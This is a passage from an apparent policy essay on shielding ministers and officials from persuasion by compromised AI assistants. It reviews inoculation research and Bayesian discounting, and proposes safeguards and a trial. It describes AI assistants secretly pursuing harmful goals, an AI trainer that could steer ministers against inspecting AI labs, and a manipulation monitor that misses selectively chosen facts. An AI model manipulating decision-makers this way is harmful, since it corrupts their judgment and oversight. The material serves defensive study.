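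Researchers found the same problem in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, each in an existing version and a version redesigned to avoid side effects. In the United States, five of the six treatments reduced belief in false claims, but four of the six also reduced belief in true ones. Four treatments reduced belief in true claims in Poland, and none had a significant effect in Hong Kong. The redesigned versions were mostly no better than the originals. When the researchers contacted the American participants a week later, both effects had disappeared.

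Training tailored to a subject can also make people doubt accurate information. Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2024), in *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News*, gave people tips for spotting misleading health news, such as checking whether a finding is too early to be useful. The tips lowered belief in inaccurate cancer headlines by 5.6 percent and in accurate ones by 7.6 percent, so people became no better at telling them apart. Critics make a similar complaint about prebunking games.

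People may doubt the news without much encouragement. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants distinguished true from false news well (d = 1.12), but they were better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32).

When most news is accurate, the harm from trusting accurate news less can outweigh the benefit of trusting false news less, as in the earlier example with 90 true headlines and 10 false ones. In a simulation by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, which van der Meer and colleagues cite, slightly increasing acceptance of reliable news improved people's information more than reducing acceptance of misinformation did.

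The comparison with AI advice is imperfect because nobody knows what share of a compromised assistant's advice would be misleading, and because people seem to notice an AI system's errors less readily than false headlines. But a trainer who measures only how often officials reject bad advice could easily make the officials' judgment worse overall.

### When is it rational to discount a source in advance?

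To warn people is to ask them to treat evidence differently before they have seen it. In *Evidential Preemption*, the philosopher Endre Begby (2021) examines a common form of warning, in which a speaker makes a claim and adds that others will say the opposite. Begby argues that if listeners have good reason to trust the speaker's claim, they also have reason to trust that the speaker has already taken the opposing evidence into account, so they don't need to change their minds much when it arrives.

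Begby notes that this can inoculate an audience against contrary evidence and calls its exploitative use "epistemic grooming". The technique also has legitimate uses, such as guiding people who can't evaluate complicated evidence themselves. For example, a doctor might warn a patient about a website that misreads vaccine statistics. Refutational preemption is safer than a bare warning in one respect, because listeners can check its explanation of what is wrong with the opposing argument.

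Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, argues that warning people about opposing views gives them no additional reason to dismiss those views. Suppose a passerby says that it is 2 p.m. but that other people may say it is 4. Mentioning the other people should make the listener less confident, because it reveals a disagreement. A constitutional law professor who warns about opposing views on a court ruling gives listeners a reason to discount what people say in a bar, but only because the professor knows more about the law than the people in the bar do. The warning doesn't justify ignoring an equally qualified professor who disagrees.

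Begby replies with the case of a listener who has good reason to trust one speaker and knows nothing about a second. Butzer answers that even then, the second speaker's disagreement is evidence, and the listener should take it into account as soon as the warning reveals it.

Butzer's view can help a minister decide how far to trust a security briefing. Suppose an intelligence officer warns that an intruder has altered the ministry's AI assistant and that it will say a certain pipeline is safe. The officer's expertise is a good reason to believe that someone tampered with the system, but a poor reason to believe that the pipeline is dangerous, which is a question for engineers. The minister should therefore rely less on the assistant's assurance without concluding that the pipeline is dangerous.

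Discounting in advance becomes more dangerous when people take disagreement as proof that the warning was right. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles, where people don't hear other views and exposure can solve the problem, from echo chambers, where people have learned to distrust outsiders and hearing from them may make matters worse. For instance, if a cult leader predicts that outsiders will call the group a cult, every outsider who does so makes the leader look more trustworthy.

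After a briefing about a compromised assistant, a minister may take the assistant's denial that anyone has altered it as a sign of guilt. But an honest assistant would deny it too, so the denial is hardly evidence either way.

Broad distrust can still be right. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most people around them. In *There is no fresh air*, Carey and Ventham go further and argue that people can't avoid discounting some sources in advance, because nobody has time to examine every claim. For example, chemistry students who ignore a video that rejects basic chemistry are probably using their time well.

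In *Resistance to Evidence*, Simion emphasizes the opposite obligation, to form and update beliefs on evidence that is available and undefeated. The two positions are compatible if a well-founded suspicion can defeat some evidence. That suspicion should then depend on whether the source would have made the same argument even if its conclusion were false, and it should weaken if the source proves reliable.

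### How much an argument should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much a discount can matter. It multiplies the odds before an argument by the argument's strength. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a dam needs urgent repair, which means odds of 1 to 4. An AI assistant then presents an argument that is six times as likely to turn up if the dam needs repair as if it doesn't. The new odds are

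(1 / 4) × 6 = 6 / 4,

or a probability of 60 percent. If training leads the minister to treat the argument as worth only 1.5 to 1, the odds become 1.5 to 4, or 27 percent. A minister who orders repairs whenever they are more likely than not to be necessary would act in the first case and do nothing in the second.

The right discount depends on how likely the assistant is to be manipulative. Suppose an honest assistant would find such a strong argument 60 percent of the time if the dam needed repair and 10 percent of the time if it didn't. An assistant that secretly served a construction company would produce one every time. If m is the chance that the assistant is manipulative, the argument's strength is

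[0.6(1 − m) + m] / [0.1(1 − m) + m].

| Chance that the assistant is manipulative | Strength of the argument | Probability that the dam needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 to 1 | 60% |
| 1% | 5.5 to 1 | 58% |
| 10% | 3.4 to 1 | 46% |
| 47% | 1.5 to 1 | 27% |

The minister should therefore cut the argument's strength to 1.5 to 1 only if they think the assistant is almost as likely to be manipulative as honest. If they think there is a 1 percent chance that it is manipulative, they should hardly discount the argument.

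The calculation assumes that the minister has to take the argument on trust. If the argument relies on photographs of cracks, an engineer can inspect the dam. Once the engineer has confirmed the cracks, it no longer matters much who pointed them out. The minister may still want to ask what the assistant left out, because a persuader with an interest in the outcome has a reason to hide inconvenient facts. If the assistant gives the price of a new dam but not of a simple repair, the minister can reasonably suspect that the repair is cheap.

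### When a discount pays

Whether to discount an argument also depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let s be the share of persuasive arguments that would lead the minister to a wrong decision. Being misled costs M, and rejecting a sound argument costs L. If training blocks a fraction a of the misleading arguments and a fraction b of the sound ones, it does more good than harm when

s × a × M > (1 − s) × b × L.

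If training makes someone equally resistant to all arguments, then a = b, and the training is worthwhile only if s is greater than L / (L + M). Selective training is worthwhile at a much lower s. The table compares general training with selective training that blocks 60 percent of misleading arguments and 10 percent of sound ones. The losses are invented, and in each case the assistant argues for the action in the first column.

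| Action | Cost of being misled, compared with rejecting a sound argument | General resistance pays if the misleading share is above | Selective training pays if the misleading share is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuating a town below a dam | One-tenth | 91% | 63% |
| Renewing a small subsidy | Equal | 50% | 14% |
| Buying an expensive weapons system | 10 times | 9% | 1.6% |
| Launching a missile strike | 100 times | 1% | 0.2% |

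A minister should therefore be much easier to persuade to evacuate a town than to launch a missile. Training that raises suspicion by the same amount for every decision would be too weak for the missile strike or too strong for the evacuation. When there is time, the minister can check an argument before accepting or rejecting it, and a false alarm may waste only an hour of someone's work.

The misleading share is also smaller than the share of manipulative attempts, because a manipulator sometimes argues for the right decision. For example, a construction company's assistant might exaggerate the danger from a dam that does need repair.

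Nobody has measured what share of unwarranted and warranted changes of mind hardening blocks in leaders. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning blocked about 36 percent of complete reversals when the AI argued for the economists' view, but they didn't test it on an AI arguing for a misconception. If the warning would have blocked about the same share of those reversals, it only makes people harder to persuade in general. For decisions where accepting a misleading argument and rejecting a sound one are equally harmful, it would then do more harm than good unless most of the assistant's persuasive arguments were misleading.

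### Can training leave room for good arguments?

One answer is to train people to recognize tactics rather than to defend particular conclusions. A minister who has learned to ask what evidence is missing can put that question to an assistant, a lobbyist or their own staff. This is fairer than memorizing answers to one side's arguments, but it can still make people doubt accurate information. The cancer tips reduced belief in accurate news even though they too targeted warning signs rather than conclusions.

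Training can also teach people what deserves their trust. Sagarin and colleagues' lessons on advertising made legitimate appeals to authority more persuasive and fake ones less so. A later attempt with news was less successful. In the American and Polish experiments, tips for recognizing both balanced and biased reporting still lowered belief in true claims. Practice with feedback, like the exercises that Leder and colleagues added to Bad News, may be more promising than a list of tips.

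Rewarding accuracy might also help, since financial incentives improved people's judgment of headlines without making them stricter. A trainer could score officials on how well they separate sound briefings from misleading ones. Rejecting a sound briefing and accepting a misleading one could carry equal penalties, or the more harmful mistake could carry a heavier one. This works only when the trainer knows the right answer, which is feasible for past decisions about dams or vaccines but much harder for a dispute about whether a war is just.

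### Who chooses the beliefs to protect?

Someone has to decide which of a leader's beliefs an inoculation should protect. An AI company could teach its executives to rebut every argument for delaying a new model and call this resistance to manipulation. A governing party could likewise train its ministers to rebut every argument against its economic policy. Nguyen regards echo chambers as excellent tools for maintaining and expanding power, and whoever controls leaders' training could use it for the same purpose. Trainers could also do harm without bad motives, since people rarely recognize which of their own beliefs are mistaken.

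The danger is greatest when leaders share a serious moral error. Suppose someone had trained British legislators in the 1780s to resist arguments against the slave trade. Issue-based inoculation would have rebutted the abolitionists' weaker claims and warned that more were coming. Technique-based training could have done similar damage by teaching legislators to distrust emotional appeals. In 1788, campaigners published a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, packed with people lying side by side. A legislator with that training might have dismissed the diagram, even though it showed fewer people than the ship had carried on some voyages.

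A permanent discount can keep such an error in place for a long time. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an accepted practice is a grave wrong, then hears five independent arguments that it is, each worth 6 to 1. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 99 percent. If the leader counts each argument as only 1.5 to 1, the probability rises to 7 percent. Real arguments overlap, and moral arguments rarely have a measurable strength, but repeatedly discounting them has a similar effect.

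Carey and Ventham discuss John Stuart Mill's worry that people who never defend their beliefs, even correct moral ones, come to hold them as "dead dogmas". Inoculation includes opposing arguments, but Mill also thought that people should hear those arguments from someone who sincerely believes them, and a trainer's weakened version doesn't meet that standard. An official learning to defend human approval of military strikes should therefore also hear from a colleague who really wants to abolish it.

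Leaving leaders completely open to moral argument is also risky, because an AI system that could persuade a leader to give up a cruel policy might also persuade one to adopt it. For the most serious commitments, it is safer to control how leaders change their minds than to try to prevent them from doing so. A government could require that nobody abandon such a commitment based only on conversations with an AI system, and that any change wait until people on both sides have examined the arguments. A sound argument would usually still be convincing after the delay. However, people would continue to suffer from an unjust policy in the meantime, so the delay needs a fixed end.

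## What could a protection program for decision-makers contain?

A protection program could combine training with rules for the few decisions that are hard to undo. Training helps only if officials apply it during the conversation that matters, but a waiting period or a person appointed to argue against the decision can help even if they notice nothing wrong. Researchers have tested some of these measures on the public. Others are only proposals, and nobody seems to have tested a whole program on officials.

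### AI as a trainer

Writing refutations takes a lot of staff time, and AI can do much of the work. *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested MindFort, a website where a chatbot pretends to believe a misconception and prompts the user to disprove it. Sixty-one people each covered four subjects, such as binge drinking and dental hygiene. They talked to the chatbot about one, read an essay supporting the correct belief about another, wrote their own refutations for a third and had no training on the fourth. For each subject, they then read an essay attacking the correct belief.

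After the attack, certainty on a 15-point scale fell by 2.18 points without training, 1.80 after reading, 1.62 after writing and 0.50 after the chatbot. In a direct comparison, the chatbot did significantly better than no training, but not significantly better than reading or writing. When the researchers adjusted for how far each person's certainty fell without training, the chatbot also did significantly better than reading and writing. But in an analysis that accounted for differences between people and between topics, none of the three methods was significantly better than no training. Over the whole lesson, including the training itself, certainty fell less with reading (0.54) than with the chatbot (1.35), but the difference wasn't significant. The attack came immediately after the training, so the experiment didn't test how long any protection lasts.

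*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 5,432 registered American voters just before the 2024 election. The same team built ElectionBot, an online tool that drafts prebunking articles. Some participants read an AI-written article or talked to a chatbot that rebutted rumors about voter fraud or outdated voter rolls. Others received neutral material. Everyone then read two real articles that spread the rumors.

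The rebuttals lowered belief in the rumors by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10. About a week later, among the 4,385 people who answered again, the difference was 0.20 points. Belief in rumors that the material hadn't covered also fell, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later.

The chatbot did no better than the article. In a simple comparison, the article lowered belief by 0.66 points and the chatbot by 0.29, a difference just short of statistical significance. The article group had only 624 people, so the estimate is imprecise. About 31 percent of those assigned to the chatbot sent it fewer than three messages, which may explain its weaker result. A ministry could therefore start with a short article and add a chatbot only if officials want to practice.

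### If the trainer is also the persuader

An AI trainer learns what a minister believes, which arguments the minister finds hard to answer and how the minister responds to pressure, and it could use this information later. It could also choose which arguments to rebut. A trainer built by an AI company could train ministers to resist every argument for inspecting AI laboratories and call this protection against manipulation. Its influence would be wider if the training also made ministers doubt arguments it hadn't mentioned, as happened with the election rumors.

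People may be less guarded with a trainer than with an ordinary assistant. Szabó and colleagues read the MindFort conversations and concluded that the chatbot's friendly, cooperative manner built trust and seemed to lower users' defenses. They suggest using one chatbot to attack a belief and another to help the user defend it. This would make the attack feel more like a real threat, but it wouldn't protect the user if the same company controlled both chatbots.

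Critics of a policy can check a one-page article before any minister sees it, but nobody can review a thousand private conversations in advance. The reviewers need to include people who disagree with each other. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) reports a separate experiment in which AI-written articles were as effective without further human review as with it, once experts had refined the instructions for writing them. But that experiment measured how well the articles reduced belief in a rumor, which an unfair article could also do.

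### Sparring with an AI

A minister could also practice against an AI persuader and learn afterward how far their views had shifted. This is still a proposal. The closest evidence is the older experiment with the fake stockbroker, in which people resisted persuasion better after seeing from their own answers that they had been fooled.

Suppose a minister rates support for a new dam at 70 out of 100 and writes down why. An AI then argues against the dam for 15 minutes, and the minister's rating falls to 40. The trainer goes through the transcript, marks the misleading claims and supplies the evidence the AI left out, and the minister rates the dam a third time. If the third rating is 68, the AI had misled the minister, but if it is 42, most of the change was warranted. The trainer should score the difference between the second and third ratings, because scoring the drop from 70 to 40 would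 teach the minister never to change their mind. The third rating isn't a perfect standard, since some of the AI's influence may remain.

An interface called DISARM shows what such a transcript might look like. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans sought advice from an AI that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. For some participants, the interface began labeling manipulative passages after the third reply and explained the motive behind each. These participants' beliefs moved 3.3 points toward the AI's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who saw no labels.

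DISARM relied on the manipulative AI's own plans to identify its tactics, and an intruder wouldn't provide those. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either. But in a sparring session, the trainer controls the persuader and can save its plans and use them to label its tactics accurately. It is less clear that practice with labels would help in a later conversation without them. The experiment also didn't include an honest adviser, so it can't show whether labels would make people reject good advice.

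### Slowing down the AI and the decision

Some measures depend less on the minister's ability to resist. A ministry could limit the speed and length of the assistant's replies, perhaps only when it advises on irreversible decisions. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, such limits eliminated AI's lead over elite debaters, but the AI was still about as persuasive as they were. A minister in a hurry might also open another chatbot.

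A protection program could include a waiting period before decisions. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes computer security research in which screens that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times as likely to make an informed choice. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin estimated in 2017 that waiting periods for buying handguns reduced gun homicides in American states by about 17 percent. Those waiting periods probably work mainly by giving anger time to pass, so they are only indirect evidence that a delay would protect against persuasion.

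Delaying a decision by a few days won't give AI persuasion enough time to wear off. In the smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran on their chatbot platform, more than half of the effect remained after three weeks. The delay is useful because it lets other people examine the argument, but a minister who spends it talking to the same assistant may become more convinced. Some decisions can't wait, and a manipulative assistant could exploit this by inventing a deadline. The rule requiring the delay should name who can waive it, and that person should confirm the deadline without using the assistant.

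Before opening the assistant, the minister could also write down their current view, the reasons for it and what evidence would change it. In the closest tests, people committed to a judgment before seeing an AI's recommendation. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, this kind of measure has reduced overreliance on AI more reliably than explanations have, at least for single decisions. But three such measures failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The note should stay private, because politicians who expect to justify themselves may defend their first view more stubbornly.

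### Someone to argue the other side

A minister can look for the other side's arguments without help. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence. Asking participants whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite largely removed their bias toward their own side, while asking them to be unbiased didn't help. A minister could ask themselves the same question about an AI's evidence, though this won't reveal studies the AI left out.

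An official who has to argue the other side can look for that missing study. Ideally, this official believes that side, since Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that sincere dissent led people to more and better solutions than an assigned devil's advocate did. If nobody in the ministry disagrees, an assigned opponent may still find an omission, but colleagues can easily treat the exercise as a formality.

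A program could include an AI from another supplier that argues the other side within minutes. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they couldn't read. They were right 88 percent of the time after two AI systems had argued for opposite answers, compared with 60 percent without any help. Each question had a correct answer, and the debaters could quote verified passages. Neither condition holds in a dispute about whether a war is just, and two systems trained on similar data may leave out the same facts.

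An independent AI could also watch the conversation and give warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a monitor, drawn as a barking cartoon dog, on 150 people who were planning a trip to Paris and preparing a presentation. The assistant they used flattered them, promoted an overpriced hotel and introduced topics they hadn't asked about. Without the monitor, people followed 71.7 percent of the assistant's slanted suggestions. With warnings they could dismiss, they followed 53.7 percent. The figure was about 60 percent for people briefed on the tactics beforehand and 63 percent for those who had to write a reply to each warning, but neither improvement was statistically significant.

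Each group had only 30 people, so these comparisons are rough. About a third of the dismissible warnings appeared on replies the researchers had meant to be clean. The monitor checked for five fairly recognizable tactics and would probably fail to flag a briefing made up of accurate but selectively chosen facts.

### Cost and likely failures

The times in this table are rough guesses.

| Measure | Minister's time | Evidence | Likely failure |
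|---|---|---|---|
| Short warning | Under a minute per conversation | Tested against AI persuaders | The minister stops reading it |
| Article or training chatbot | 10 minutes per subject | Tested on the public, with small effects | The AI uses other arguments |
| Sparring | 1 hour per session | Proposal | The minister learns to distrust everything |
| Slower, shorter replies | Some delay in every conversation | Tested in political conversations | The minister uses another chatbot |
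| Private note beforehand | 5 minutes per decision | Mixed results from related tasks | The minister clings to the note |
| Waiting period | Little work, but days of delay | Indirect | The minister waives it under pressure |
| Human or AI opponent | 1 hour per decision | Promising results from related tasks | The opponent relies on the same source |

Training takes a lot of time when it has to cover many subjects and needs regular boosters. Ten minutes a month on each of 20 subjects would take 40 hours a year. An hour with an opponent before each of five irreversible decisions would take five hours, plus staff preparation time. For those decisions, a ministry should prioritize the opponent and the waiting period over training. Training would be more useful for the hundreds of smaller conversations that those two measures could not cover.

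### A trial with real officials

A trial could recruit 600 legislators, senior civil servants, former ministers and AI company executives from several countries. All of them would read the four-sentence warning that Orchinik and Rand tested, because a more expensive program should have to outperform it. The researchers would then randomly assign them to four groups. One group would receive nothing more, and the other three would receive training, decision rules, or both. The training would consist of an article and two sparring sessions. The rules would require a private note, a two-day wait and a conversation with an opponent.

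Half of the participants would receive the training and half would not, so the comparison would have 300 people on each side. The same is true of the rules. Using the earlier formula, the trial could reliably detect effects of about

d = √(15.7 / 300) ≈ 0.23.

If a third of the participants dropped out, the figure would rise to 0.28.

Participants would use an assistant built for the trial. As in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, they would first use it normally for four weeks to get used to it. Over the next eight weeks, each would decide eight cases based on past decisions in other countries, with the names changed. Independent experts would review all the evidence beforehand and keep only cases where they agreed on the better option.

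Each case would begin with a short memo. For half of the participants, the memo would favor the better option, and the assistant would use selected evidence to argue for the worse one. For the other half, the memo would favor the worse option, and the assistant would argue honestly for the better one. The trial would therefore measure resistance to misleading arguments and openness to honest ones on the same cases. The assistant could adapt to objections and would have access to the training materials, since a real attacker might obtain them.

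The main outcome would be how well participants told sound arguments from misleading ones. The table shows two invented results.

| | Persuaded by the sound case | Persuaded by the misleading case | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 60% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Successful program | 58% | 25% | 0.9 |
| Program that only hardens people | 42% | 25% | 0.5 |

Both programs would score the same in a trial that tested only resistance. The researchers should also record how often participants waived the rules, and give them two more cases six months later to see which effects had lasted.

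Participants would have to agree beforehand to receive some misleading advice, without knowing which advice it would be. The assistant should have no connection to their real work, and no case should concern a decision that is still open. After the last case, the program should show them every misleading claim and important omission. It should also show them which advice was sound, because in the DISARM experiment, trust in AI generally fell in both groups by the end.

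The transcripts would need strict protection, because a record of which arguments changed an official's mind would be very useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate that person later. Employers and the assistant's supplier should never receive individual results, and the researchers should delete the transcripts after analyzing them.
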